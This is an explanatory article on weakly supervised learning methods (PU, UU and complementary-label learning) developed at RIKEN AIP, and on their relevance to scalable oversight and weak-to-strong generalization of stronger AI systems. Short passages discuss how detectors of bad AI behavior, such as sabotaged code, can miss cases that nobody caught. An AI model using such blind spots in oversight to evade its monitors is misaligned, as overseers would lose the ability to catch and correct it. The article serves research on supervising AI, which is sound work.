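# Weakly supervised learning at RIKEN AIP, and whether it helps people oversee stronger AI

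## What weak supervision is and who studies it at RIKEN

Weakly supervised learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with training data whose labels are missing, incomplete or wrong. In ordinary supervised learning, a program learns to sort things, such as emails, X-rays or speech recordings, from many examples that people have already sorted correctly. Weakly supervised learning also aims to sort new cases correctly, but it does not assume that every training example comes with the right answer. One of the groups that developed its mathematics works at RIKEN, a national research institute in Japan. Some of the same researchers now apply it to the newer problem of how people can supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task.

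Suppose volunteers label photographs from a forest camera as fox, dog or wolf. They never get to the first photograph, so it has no label. The second is blurred, so a volunteer gives it a partial label, such as "fox or dog" or "not a wolf". The third shows a husky, which a volunteer wrongly labels as a wolf. In *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026) call these three cases incomplete, inexact and inaccurate supervision.

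Commerce produces such data as a by-product. Sugiyama (2023), in *Machine Learning from Weak, Noisy, and Biased Supervision*, gives the example of online advertisements. A person who clicks on an advertisement presumably likes it, but a person who does not click may dislike it, or may like it and have no time. The website therefore has some positive examples, many that could be either positive or negative, and no confirmed negatives.

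### Risk, and how to estimate it without clean labels

In most of their work, RIKEN researchers start from the standard method for training a classifier and ask which step fails without clean (correct) labels.

A classifier is a function that assigns inputs to classes. With two classes, it takes an input x and returns a number g(x), whose sign gives the prediction, such as plus for "wolf" and minus for "not a wolf". The clean label y is the correct answer, either +1 or −1. A loss ℓ(g(x), y) is the penalty for the output g(x) when the clean label is y. The simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, but it jumps between those values, and training adjusts the classifier in small steps that rely on a smooth slope. Practitioners therefore use a smooth loss instead, such as the logistic loss, which grows as the classifier becomes more confidently wrong.

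The risk is the average loss over all the examples the classifier might meet, with their clean labels:

R(g) = E[ℓ(g(x), y)]

Nobody can compute the true risk, because nobody has all the examples. The usual alternative is empirical risk minimization, which chooses the classifier with the smallest average loss on the training set. If the training examples are independent draws from the same source as future ones, this average approaches the true risk as the sample grows. But calculating the loss for each example requires its label y, so the average can't be computed without clean labels.

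Risk rewriting is the attempt to get the same quantity from other data, and it works more often than one might expect. Suppose researchers are testing a classifier that looks for wolves, and 30 percent of all the photographs show one. They have some photographs confirmed to show wolves and a large unsorted set, but none confirmed to be free of wolves. The classifier flags 90 percent of the confirmed wolves and 35 percent of the unsorted photographs. Out of every 100 unsorted photographs, about 30 show wolves, and the classifier flags 27 of those. The other 8 it flags must be false alarms. Adding the 3 wolves it missed gives an error rate of 11 percent, calculated without any negative labels.

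In notation, with π for the class prior (the share of positives, here 0.3), E₊ for an average over the known positives and Eᵤ for an average over the unlabeled heap, the same calculation is:

R(g) = π E₊[ℓ(g(x), +1)] − π E₊[ℓ(g(x), −1)] + Eᵤ[ℓ(g(x), −1)]

The three terms are 0.03, −0.27 and 0.35. Each is an average over data the researchers have, multiplied by a known weight, and their sum equals the ordinary risk. Training can then use this sum in place of the average that needed clean labels. Chiang and Sugiyama, in *Unified Risk Analysis for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2023), credit this version to du Plessis and colleagues (2015).

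The calculation works only if the confirmed wolves are typical of the wolves in the heap and the researchers already know π. An error in π can change the result considerably. If wolves really made up 20 percent of the photographs, the same observations would imply an error rate of 19 percent. The researchers cannot tell which figure is right from the weak labels alone unless they make a further assumption.

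A rewriting does not always exist, and Chiang and Sugiyama give the conditions for each case. For instance, a classifier can learn from two unlabeled sets of examples if the sets contain different shares of positives and those shares are known. If the shares are equal, the sets are statistically identical, a denominator in the formula becomes zero, and more data does not help. Similarly, a classifier can learn from unlabeled data together with pairs of examples known only to belong to the same class, unless the two classes are exactly equally common.

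Chiang and Sugiyama describe fifteen such settings in a single framework, including learning from positive and unlabeled data and learning from complementary labels, such as "not a wolf". In each setting, the observed data are a contaminated version of the clean data. If we know how the data were contaminated, we can often undo it, in many cases by inverting a matrix. Sugiyama said in 2023 that the approach is attractive in practice because it leaves the choice of loss, classifier and training algorithm open, and allows different kinds of weak information to be used in the same training run.

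### Three kinds of label error

Wrong labels need a further distinction, because the cure depends on what brings the errors about.

The mildest case is random error. The volunteers accidentally mislabel one photograph in ten with one of the two other labels, regardless of which animal it shows or how clear the picture is.

With class-conditional errors the rate depends on the true class and on nothing else. Perhaps the volunteers record 30 percent of wolves as dogs but hardly ever get a fox wrong, and every photograph of a wolf runs the same 30 percent risk. A transition matrix holds all of this in one table, with a row for each true class and a column for each recorded class. Here the wolf row would read 0 for fox, 0.3 for dog and 0.7 for wolf. (Random error is the special case in which every class has the same error rate, spread evenly over the wrong labels.)

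Instance-dependent errors vary with the particular example as well. For instance, people almost always label a wolf correctly in full daylight, but usually mislabel one standing half behind a tree at dusk. This is how people make mistakes, and Sugiyama says more generally in his lecture that real noise may be heaviest near the boundary between classes, where the cases are hard.

With a large enough dataset, random noise added to numerical measurements averages out. Sugiyama contrasts this with classification, where flipped labels need a specific corrective mechanism before more data will lead to the right answer. Such a correction is possible when the errors are class-conditional. With three animals, the transition matrix has nine entries, but only six are free because each row must add up to 1. Six numbers are few enough to estimate from thousands of photographs, and a researcher who has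 them can correct for the flipped labels using algebra.

With instance-dependent errors, each photograph has in effect its own matrix, but the dataset typically contains only one recorded label per photograph, so the number of unknowns grows as fast as the data. In 2023 Sugiyama called the estimation problem "extremely challenging" and described the existing solutions as heuristic. A second difficulty, probably more serious for oversight, is that a network can learn errors that follow a pattern in the pictures. If every volunteer labels huskies as wolves, the error is as regular as a correct label, so the network can fit it just as well, and nothing in the recorded labels shows that it is a mistake.

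### The programme at RIKEN

RIKEN began in 1917 as a private foundation for physics and chemistry. Its Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP) opened in April 2016 with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology, according to RIKEN AIP. Masashi Sugiyama, a professor at the University of Tokyo since 2014, has directed the center from the start. The research on weak supervision began slightly before the center opened. *Weakly Supervised Machine Learning*, Sugiyama's project page at the University of Tokyo, cites a 2014 paper on positive and unlabeled data that he published with Marthinus du Plessis and Gang Niu.

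The Imperfect Information Learning Team does most of AIP's work on weak supervision. The center regrouped its teams in 2026, and its April pamphlet that year lists this one in the Mathematical Intelligence Group, alongside teams on deep learning theory, causal inference and uncertainty quantification. The other two groups cover scientific applications and embodied AI. Sugiyama directs the center, the group and the team.

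Two of his former doctoral students appear throughout the literature. Niu joined RIKEN as a research scientist in 2018, after working as a software engineer at Baidu and an assistant professor in Tokyo, and became a senior research scientist in 2023. Takashi Ishida worked in asset management before moving into machine learning. By 2025 he held a research post at AIP and an associate professorship at the University of Tokyo, and worked part-time at the company Sakana AI. He gave a 2024 talk titled "How and how far can we supervise AI systems?"

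Both men are listed as members on RIKEN AIP's team poster from March 2026. RIKEN's page for the Imperfect Information Learning Team also listed them in August 2026, along with the visiting scientists Bo Han, Tongliang Liu, Lei Feng and Miao Xu. RIKEN AIP maintains a separate team page, which in June 2026 listed Liu, Feng and Xu but not Niu, Ishida or Han. Niu, however, still gave RIKEN as his affiliation on the 2026 overview with Wang and Sugiyama.

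The visitors matter because much of the research happens elsewhere. Han works at Hong Kong Baptist University, Liu at the University of Sydney and Feng at Southeast University in Nanjing, and papers from this circle often have authors in several countries. "RIKEN's methods" is therefore a loose term for methods with at least one RIKEN author, and another university may have contributed as much to some of them.

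The fullest statement of the approach is a book. Sugiyama, Bao and colleagues set it out in *Machine Learning from Weak Supervision*, which MIT Press published in August 2022. The six authors are Sugiyama, Han Bao, Ishida, Nan Lu, Tomoya Sakai and Niu, and the subtitle, *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach*, describes the contents accurately. It does not describe everything the group does. Co-teaching, in which two networks pick out training examples for each other, came from the same circle of authors, and Sugiyama's own summary of it in 2023 was that it had no theory but was very robust in experiments. The March 2026 poster also has papers on aligning language models with human preferences, among them one on keeping a reward model accurate while the language model it scores is changing. (A reward model is a model trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer they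 will prefer.)

### When nobody can supply the clean label

The traditional motive for weak supervision was the cost of labels. Sugiyama's project page gives expense and privacy as the reasons full supervision is often out of reach, and his 2023 lecture cites medicine, disaster response and robotics as fields where large labeled datasets are hard to get. In most such cases a correct label exists and somebody could produce it. For example, a zoologist could go through the forest photographs, or a hospital could pay for a second opinion. Researchers who cannot afford to label everything can still buy a small clean test set and find out whether their method worked.

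That option may not exist when people supervise advanced AI. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the behavior that gets high ratings. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, that this depends on people being able to tell good behavior from bad. Their example is a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Reviewers could not reliably judge whether such code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, and paying for more reviewers might not help.

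Scalable oversight methods let limited supervisors evaluate or train AI systems on tasks they cannot fully judge themselves. In one method, models criticize the outputs of other models so that people see flaws they would have missed. Another breaks a large problem into parts small enough for a person to check. The RIKEN group's own proposal, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), uses complementary labels from narrow specialists to evaluate AI systems.

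Burns and colleagues instead left the supervisor weak and asked how far a strong model could surpass it. They could not run the experiment with humans and a superhuman model, so they used a small model in place of the human. First, they trained this small model, the weak teacher, on clean labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on clean labels to see what it could do with proper supervision, and called that result the strong ceiling. Weak-to-strong generalization has occurred if the student ends up more accurate than its teacher.

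The score for such an experiment is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher gets 60 percent of the test questions right, the strong ceiling is 80 percent and the student reaches 70 percent, then the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student scores 0 if it only matches its teacher, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and below 0 if it does worse than its teacher. The measure can mislead because it is relative. The same ten-point improvement would give a PGR of only 0.25 if the ceiling were 100 percent. Later studies, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), have kept both the procedure and the formula.

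Two of the three numbers in the PGR formula come from models trained on clean labels, and grading all three also requires clean labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they used correct answers for research purposes, and that none will be available for tasks where humans cannot evaluate a superhuman model. PGR can show that a training method works where the experimenters already know the answers, but whether it will work equally well where they don't has to be inferred.

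The students also differ in what they know before they see the weak labels. In much of the older work, the network starts with random weights and has to learn everything about wolves from the flawed data. The strong student in the OpenAI experiments has already learned a great deal in pretraining. The teacher's labels may therefore only need to point it toward something it can already do, which is a reason for optimism that the older theory doesn't include.

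Burns and colleagues describe their problem as a special type of weakly supervised learning. They add that a weak model's errors are instance-dependent, which makes them much harder to handle than uniform noise. The two fields therefore share a problem, including its hardest version. A human overseer's mistakes are also likely to be instance-dependent, concentrated on the difficult cases and often common to many overseers at once. The methods from RIKEN and its collaborators rely on known, estimated or assumed information about how the labels went wrong, such as a class prior, a transition matrix or a rule for which examples to trust. The question is which of these methods still work when the labels come from a person judging a more capable system, and where that information would come from if nobody can produce a clean label to check it against.

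## Learning from positive and unlabeled examples

The simplest way to train a classifier without negative examples is to treat the unlabeled ones as negative. Suppose researchers have 100 photographs confirmed to show wolves and 1,000 unsorted ones, 300 of which also show wolves. If they label the whole unsorted set "not a wolf", 300 of the 400 wolves in the training data have the wrong label. The confirmed wolves look no different from the others, so a classifier that predicts these labels as well as possible will call any wolf "not a wolf" with 75 percent confidence. Adding more unsorted photographs raises that figure.

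The resulting classifier still scores wolves higher than foxes, because only wolves ever carry the positive label, but its cut-off is in the wrong place. Correcting the cut-off requires π, the share of positives. PU learning, which trains on positive and unlabeled examples, mostly works by building π into the training.

### Recovering the missing negatives

With labels of both kinds, the risk splits into a part for the positives and a part for the negatives:

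R(g) = π E₊[ℓ(g(x), +1)] + (1 − π) E₋[ℓ(g(x), −1)]

Here E₋ is an average over true negatives. The researchers can estimate the first term from their confirmed wolves, but they have no data for the second. They do know that the unlabeled heap is a mixture, with a share π of positives and a share 1 − π of negatives. If they score the whole heap as though it were negative, the average loss must therefore be:

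Eᵤ[ℓ(g(x), −1)] = π E₊[ℓ(g(x), −1)] + (1 − π) E₋[ℓ(g(x), −1)]

The last term is the one they need. The term before it is the unfair charge for the wolves hidden in the heap, and they can measure that charge by scoring the confirmed wolves as negative too. Subtracting it leaves:

(1 − π) E₋[ℓ(g(x), −1)] = Eᵤ[ℓ(g(x), −1)] − π E₊[ℓ(g(x), −1)]

The negative part of the risk is the loss from treating the unlabeled data as negative, minus π times the loss from treating the positives as negative. Adding the positive part gives the three-term formula from the previous section. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible samples equals the true risk.

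The formula took two papers to reach this form. In 2014 du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, derived a version for counted mistakes: 2π times the share of positives missed, plus the share of unlabeled examples flagged, minus π. Ordinary software can minimize this by giving the two datasets different weights. The factor of 2 works because, when mistakes are counted, the penalties for calling an example positive and for calling it negative always add up to 1. The popular hinge loss, which keeps growing as a prediction gets worse, lacks this property and leaves an extra penalty on the positives.

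That penalty can ruin the result. du Plessis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from sevens, using 550 positive and 550 unlabeled examples. When 90 percent of the unlabeled digits were zeros, the classifier trained with the hinge loss labeled every digit a zero, for an error rate of 9.92 percent. A "ramp" loss, which levels off so that the two penalties do add up to 1, reduced the error to 1.78 percent. But the ramp loss is harder to minimize, because training can get stuck in a poor solution. *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015) removed the need for the penalties to add up to 1 by keeping the terms separate. The estimate is then correct for any standard loss, and with some losses, including the logistic loss, training a simple linear classifier can't get stuck in a poor solution.

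PU learning can even beat ordinary training. Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, compared upper bounds on the errors of the two approaches. The bound for PU learning is lower when

π/√n₊ + 1/√nᵤ < (1 − π)/√n₋

where n₊, nᵤ and n₋ are the numbers of positive, unlabeled and negative examples. If the classes are equally common and unlabeled data are practically unlimited, this just says that PU learning has the advantage whenever the researchers have more labeled positives than labeled negatives. A comparison of upper bounds doesn't settle which classifier will be better in a given case, and the result assumes a model of limited flexibility, which a deep network is not.

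### When the estimate falls below zero

Suppose π is 0.4, and a network's average loss is 0.3 on the unlabeled photographs and 0.9 on the confirmed wolves when both sets are treated as negative. The estimated negative part of the risk is then 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.06.

A true average loss cannot be negative. If the network treated the hidden wolves the same way as the confirmed ones, they alone would contribute 0.36 to the unlabeled loss, more than the 0.3 observed for the whole heap. Unless the sample is very unusual, the network has memorized the confirmed wolves and is labeling many of the hidden ones "not a wolf". This is overfitting, where good results on the training examples do not carry over to new ones. Further training makes it worse, because the formula subtracts the loss on confirmed wolves when they are treated as "not a wolf", and the network can lower its score by making that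 loss as large as possible. If the loss has no upper limit, as with the logistic loss, the score can keep falling indefinitely.

In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) showed this happening on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained a network to separate even digits from odd ones using 100 labeled positives and 59,900 unlabeled images. The estimated risk on the training data kept falling and went below zero. On test data, the PU network's risk started lower than that of a network trained on ordinary labels but ended higher.

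Their correction puts a floor under the negative part:

R̃(g) = π E₊[ℓ(g(x), +1)] + max{0, Eᵤ[ℓ(g(x), −1)] − π E₊[ℓ(g(x), −1)]}

In the example above, the −0.06 becomes 0. The floor alone would only stop the network from going further wrong. So when the negative part falls below zero on one of the small batches of data used in training, the algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction, which undoes some of the memorizing. The floor also introduces a bias, because an estimate that can't fall too low will on average come out slightly too high. Kiryo and colleagues proved that for a fixed classifier this bias shrinks exponentially as the data grow, provided that the classifier's true loss on negatives is above zero.

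Kiryo and colleagues tested nnPU on MNIST, newsgroup posts, a large numerical dataset called epsilon, and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. For CIFAR-10, they made vehicles the positive class and animals the negative class. They used 1,000 labeled positives, the entire training set as unlabeled data, and networks of 5 to 13 layers, and they repeated each experiment with ten random draws of the data. The uncorrected method, uPU, overfitted on all four datasets, and nnPU did not. nnPU also beat ordinary supervised training on three of the four datasets and roughly matched it on the newsgroup posts. The comparison with supervised training is weaker evidence for nnPU, because they used the 2016 theory to choose a number of labeled negatives that gave PU learning a chance to do better. For CIFAR-10, their formula gives about 560 negatives.

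### Where π comes from

All of this assumes that π is known, but in practice someone has to estimate it. *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, 2016) showed that positive and unlabeled examples can be enough. Suppose 20 percent of the confirmed wolves are howling, and 6 percent of the unsorted photographs show a howling animal. If all of those animals are wolves, then wolves make up 0.06/0.2, or 30 percent, of the unsorted photographs. If some are huskies, the estimate is too high. Estimating π therefore requires some positives that no negative resembles, and nobody can confirm from the weak labels that such positives exist.

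How much damage a wrong estimate does depends on how common the positives are. du Plessis and colleagues showed that training with an estimate π̂ when the true share is π amounts to training for a third value, the effective class prior:

π̃ = (2π̂ − π) / (2π̂ − 2π + 1)

If the true share is 0.9 and the researchers use 0.8, the effective value is 0.875, which is closer to the true share than their estimate was. If the true share is 0.3 and they use 0.2, the effective value is 0.125, and the classifier will miss wolves because training treats them as far rarer than they are. If they use 0.15, half the true share, the effective value is zero and the classifier does best in training by calling everything negative. This sensitivity is awkward for oversight, because the positives, such as sabotaged code among a model's ordinary outputs, would often be rare.

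Kiryo and colleagues trained nnPU with values of π up to 20 percent too low or too high. Values that were too low generally did more harm. On CIFAR-10, the value 20 percent too high gave the best result, apparently because a larger π triggers the correction more often and so limits overfitting. Tuning π for accuracy may therefore produce a value that differs from the true share of positives in the data. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) still assumes that π is known and suggests estimating it when it isn't.

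### When the labeled positives are not typical

The formula also requires the labeled positives to be a random sample of all positives, and violating this requirement can be worse than using an inaccurate value of π.

Suppose that half the wolves in the forest pass the camera at night, and that volunteers confirm only wolves they see in daylight. Out of every 100 unsorted photographs, 15 show a wolf by day, 15 show one by night and 70 show other animals. A classifier that flags only the daytime wolves, and all of them, misses every wolf at night, so its true error rate is 15 percent. But it makes no mistakes on the confirmed wolves and flags 15 percent of the unsorted photographs, so the formula gives an estimated error of 0 + 0.15 − 0.3, or −15 percent. A perfect classifier's estimate is zero. The uncorrected method would therefore rank the daytime-only classifier above the perfect one,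 and the non-negative correction, which raises −15 percent to zero, would rank them equally.

Estimating π from the same photographs doesn't help. Daytime wolves make up 15 percent of the heap, so a good estimator would give 0.15, and the method would learn the category "wolf in daylight" with no sign of an error. A detector of bad AI behavior trained on confirmed incidents has the same weakness, since those are the incidents somebody caught.

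Some methods try to model how the labeled positives were selected, but they need information about that selection. The hardest case is a kind of positive that nobody ever labels, because no reweighting of the labeled examples can represent it.

### Comparing methods without negative examples

By 2025 there were many PU methods and little agreement about which was best. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), including Niu and Sugiyama, ran seventeen of them under the same conditions on two image datasets and two smaller ones. They found two problems in how researchers had been testing these methods.

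Many earlier papers chose settings such as the learning rate and stopping point using a validation set with labeled negatives. PU learning is meant for cases where no such set is available, and a team that had one could train on its negatives. Wang and colleagues tested two substitutes. "Proxy accuracy" is 2π times the share of known positives that the classifier flags, plus the share of unlabeled examples that it does not flag, where π is the share of positives among the unlabeled examples. On average this equals the true accuracy plus π, so it ranks classifiers correctly if π is right. The second substitute does not require π. It measures how often a known positive scores higher than an unlabeled example, as a stand-in for the AUC, the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative. The positives hidden among the unlabeled examples compress the scale of this measure but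 do not change how it ranks classifiers.

For most methods, scores were a point or two lower when settings were chosen by proxy accuracy instead of the true labels. For a few, they were much lower. Holistic-PU reached 81.8 percent on one CIFAR-10 task when settings were chosen by the true labels, but only 50.2 percent, no better than a coin flip, when they were chosen by proxy accuracy. The published scores of such a method are a poor guide to what a user without negatives would get. Both substitutes also depend on the random-sample assumption. In the forest example, each would rank the classifier that misses the wolves at night above the perfect one.

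The other problem was where the labeled positives come from. The formulas above assume two separately collected sets, one of confirmed positives and one unlabeled heap. Many benchmarks were instead built from a single heap by labeling some of its positives and removing them. If 30 percent of the photographs show wolves and the volunteers label and remove half of those, wolves appear in only 17.6 percent of the remaining photographs, but the method still uses 30 percent. Labeling more positives increases this mismatch, and Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the number of labeled positives rose. They fix this by putting the labeled positives back into the heap when calculating the unlabeled loss.

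The effect on the two methods described above was large. The table gives accuracy in percent, with settings chosen by proxy accuracy. The two CIFAR-10 tasks divide the ten categories into positive and negative differently, and ImageNette is a set of photographs of ten things that are easy to tell apart, such as churches and parachutes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, first task | CIFAR-10, second task | ImageNette, first task |
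|---|---|---|---|
| uPU | 80.2 | 66.2 | 71.1 |
| uPU, repaired | 85.9 | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| nnPU | 82.0 | 74.3 | 75.6 |
| nnPU, repaired | 85.5 | 77.7 | 76.5 |

Without the repair, nnPU performs much better than uPU on two of the three tasks. With it, the two methods perform almost equally, and uPU is slightly better on the first task. One likely reason is that the benchmark keeps the version of the network that scores best on the validation data, which can be one from before uPU overfits. The non-negative correction may therefore matter less to someone who can stop training at the right moment.

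A different method came first on each of these three tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that some early, simple methods already do well. Niu and Sugiyama helped invent several of those methods, so they have a stake in the finding, but it rests on a mismatch that anyone can check with arithmetic.

How far PU learning lags behind ordinary training depends on the task. In *Noisy-Pair Robust Representation Alignment for Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2025) put the gap at about 14 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs, for leading methods that get neither π nor extra negatives. They attribute the gap to the network's internal representations, in which positives and negatives overlap. Their method trains the network to give similar representations to examples that appear to share a class, while limiting the influence of pairs that look mismatched.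 They report that it achieves results comparable to full supervision without being given π, including on maps of damaged buildings after disasters, where specialists can quickly mark some of the damage but not all of it.

### Learning from two unlabeled sets

PU learning still needs some confirmed positives. Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018) asked in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier from Only Unlabeled Data* whether a classifier could be trained without any labeled examples. They proved that one unlabeled set is not enough to express a classifier's risk (its expected loss). Suppose 30 percent of the photographs in a set show wolves and a classifier flags 30 percent of the photographs. It could have found every wolf or missed every one, and the count would be the same.

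UU learning needs only two unlabeled sets with different shares of positive examples. Suppose wolves appear in 80 percent of the photographs from a northern valley and 20 percent of those from a southern valley. A classifier flags 74 percent of the northern photographs and 26 percent of the southern ones. These figures give two equations with two unknowns, and the only solution is that the classifier flags 90 percent of the wolf photographs and 10 percent of the others.

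For a general loss, let θ be the share of positives in the first set and θ′ the smaller share in the second. Writing E and E′ for averages over the two sets, the risk becomes:

R(g) = a E[ℓ(g(x), +1)] − b E[ℓ(g(x), −1)] − c E′[ℓ(g(x), +1)] + d E′[ℓ(g(x), −1)]

with the weights

a = (1 − θ′)π / (θ − θ′)  
b = θ′(1 − π) / (θ − θ′)  
c = (1 − θ)π / (θ − θ′)  
d = θ(1 − π) / (θ − θ′)

Setting θ = 1 and θ′ = 0 makes b and c zero and gives ordinary supervised learning. Setting θ = 1 and θ′ = π gives the PU formula.

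All four weights have θ − θ′ underneath, so they grow without limit as the shares approach each other. For evenly balanced classes (π = 0.5), the weights behave like this:

| θ and θ′ | a and d | b and c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 12.75 | 12.25 |

In the last row, the risk is a small difference between large numbers, and the formula magnifies any chance error in the measured losses about twelvefold. Lu and colleagues proved a bound on the error that grows in the same way. For simple models, the bound also shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, so if the gap between the shares is halved, keeping the same bound takes roughly four times as much data.

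The deterioration was mild over the range they tested. When the shares changed from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, the error rose from 2.3 to 4.2 percent on MNIST and from 10.1 to 11.9 percent on CIFAR-10. The error also hardly changed when they gave the method values of θ and θ′ that were up to 20 percent wrong, and they concluded that the method "can be safely applied in the wild".

The test was more lenient than it looks. Lu and colleagues used a loss whose two penalties add up to 1. With such a loss and evenly balanced classes, changing θ and θ′ only multiplies the training objective by a constant, as long as θ stays larger than θ′, so the minimum does not move. Positives made up 49 percent of their MNIST task and 60 percent of their CIFAR-10 task, so wrong values of θ and θ′ could not have done much harm. When positives are rare, the two sets need quite different weights, and errors in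 θ and θ′ do move the minimum.

UU learning has the same overfitting problem as PU learning, since two of the four terms in its risk estimate are negative. *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets* (2019) found that severe overfitting appeared together with a negative estimated risk across datasets, models and losses, and proposed a similar correction. UU learning also assumes that the two sets contain the same kinds of positives and the same kinds of negatives, only in different proportions. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), which extends UU learning to changing conditions, keeps that assumption for the two training sets.

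### Correcting a language model's own labels

A language model can produce two such sets by sorting documents into positive and negative. Even if it makes many mistakes, the set it labels positive will usually contain a larger share of truly positive documents than the set it labels negative. *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (Asano, Kozuno and Baba, 2025) builds a training loop on this idea. Asano is affiliated with RIKEN AIP and the University of Tokyo.

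The loop begins when a language model labels every document, splitting them into two piles. Asano and colleagues then treat the piles as unlabeled sets with different shares of positives and use UU learning to train a separate classifier on them. A correction turns any negative part of the risk into a small positive penalty. The classifier relabels all the documents, which produces two purer piles for the next round. If this works, the shares of positives move toward 1 and 0, where UU learning becomes ordinary supervised learning. They ran five rounds.

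The method needs the share of true positives in each pile. In one version the researchers supplied the exact values, and in the other they estimated them from 50 correctly labeled examples. They used six tasks, listed here with the accuracy that a classifier reaches when it trains on clean labels:

| Task | Examples | Accuracy with clean labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real or fake news | 38,729 | 99.9 |
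| Satire in Romanian news | 55,608 | 99.5 |
| Safe or dangerous chatbot answers | 164,236 | 93.2 |
| Sentiment of posts about COVID-19 | 1,454 | 87.1 |
| Patents on green plastics | 11,196 | 87.7 |
| Molecules that bind strongly to a protein | 50,000 | 80.2 |

On the first three tasks, small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters supplied the initial labels. Accuracy generally rose from round to round, and the version with 50 labeled examples ended up close in accuracy to the one with exact shares. Ordinary training on the same flawed labels did poorly on the satire and safety tasks. So did two other methods that clean up labels in rounds, one by keeping only confident predictions and the other by learning the features of each class from a small labeled set.

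For the three harder tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels. Asano and colleagues compared the loop with asking these models to criticize and revise their own answers. Self-criticism slightly improved the labels for the COVID-19 posts but made them worse for patents and molecules. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 started with better labels but did not improve them, and the loop ended up with better labels than it did for the posts and molecules. These models are now old, and a current one might start with much better labels. But the comparison shows that a small classifier can find patterns across a large body of text that a much larger model missed when judging items one by one. The student that surpassed its teacher here was the smaller model, whereas in the weak-to-strong experiments the student was the larger one.

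The loop stalls when the first labels are too inaccurate. If the language model is right only half the time on a balanced task, the two piles have the same share of positives and θ − θ′ is zero. On the fake news task, where labels from Google's small Gemma model were about 60 percent accurate, even the version with exact shares improved little. On the protein task, it improved from a starting accuracy of about 55 percent. Asano and colleagues could not identify a threshold below which the method fails.

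Poor first labels also make the estimate of the shares less reliable. At 55 percent accuracy on a balanced task, the true shares are about 0.55 and 0.45. If the 50 labeled examples fall evenly into the two piles, the estimated gap between the shares has a standard error of about 0.14, which is larger than the gap itself. In roughly one draw in four, the estimate would assign the larger share to the wrong pile and push training in the wrong direction. Asano and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds, too few to show how often that happens, but they warn that 50 unrepresentative examples could spoil the estimate.

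UU learning also requires the positives in both piles to be of the same kind, but the loop's language model sorts the easy positives into one pile and leaves the ones it failed to recognize in the other. The theory would cover mistakes made at random within each class, but a language model's mistakes depend on how hard the example is. The improvements in these experiments are therefore an empirical finding about six tasks, all close to evenly balanced, and the proof by Lu and colleagues does not guarantee similar improvements on other tasks.

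The safety task comes closest to overseeing an AI system, and the loop worked on it with 50 correct labels. People could supply those labels because they can recognize an answer that explains how to build a phishing website. For a task that nobody can judge, people couldn't reliably supply even 50 correct labels, and the shares would have to be obtained another way.

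## Learning from labels that say what an example is not

The CIFAR-10 photographs fall into ten classes, including trucks, cats and ships. To give a photograph of a truck an ordinary label, a volunteer goes through the list and picks "truck". A complementary label names one class the photograph does not belong to, as in "not a cat". It takes less work to collect, because the volunteer only answers one yes-or-no question. Ishida, Niu and colleagues introduced this setting in *Learning from Complementary Labels* (2017). They also suggested using it for surveys on private matters, where people may find it easier to rule out one answer than to give the true one.

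A complementary label is easy to give, but it carries little information when there are many classes. With only two classes, "not a wolf" is as good as an ordinary label, but with ten, "not a cat" leaves nine possibilities. If the ten classes are equally common, an ordinary label carries 3.32 bits and a randomly chosen complementary label carries 0.15, about 22 times less.

### Recovering the ordinary loss

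Ishida and colleagues assume that each wrong class is equally likely to be named. With K classes, that probability is 1/(K − 1). Here K is 10, so a truck is labelled "not a cat" with probability 1/9.

Researchers can make this uniform assumption true, which is unusual in weak supervision. They pick one of the ten classes at random and ask the volunteer whether the photograph belongs to it. If the volunteer correctly answers "no", each of the nine wrong classes was equally likely to have been picked. If the answer is "yes", they have an ordinary label.

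Let ℓ(k) be the loss on a photograph if its true class were k, and let S be the sum of these losses over all K classes. The true class is y and the named class is ȳ. Since ȳ is equally likely to be any class except y, its average loss is:

average of ℓ(ȳ) = (S − ℓ(y)) / (K − 1)

Solving for the ordinary loss gives:

ℓ(y) = S − (K − 1) × average of ℓ(ȳ)

The researchers see only one named class per photograph, so they use its loss in place of the average:

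ℓ̄(ȳ) = S − (K − 1) ℓ(ȳ)

They can calculate S without knowing the true class, because the classifier gives a score to every class.

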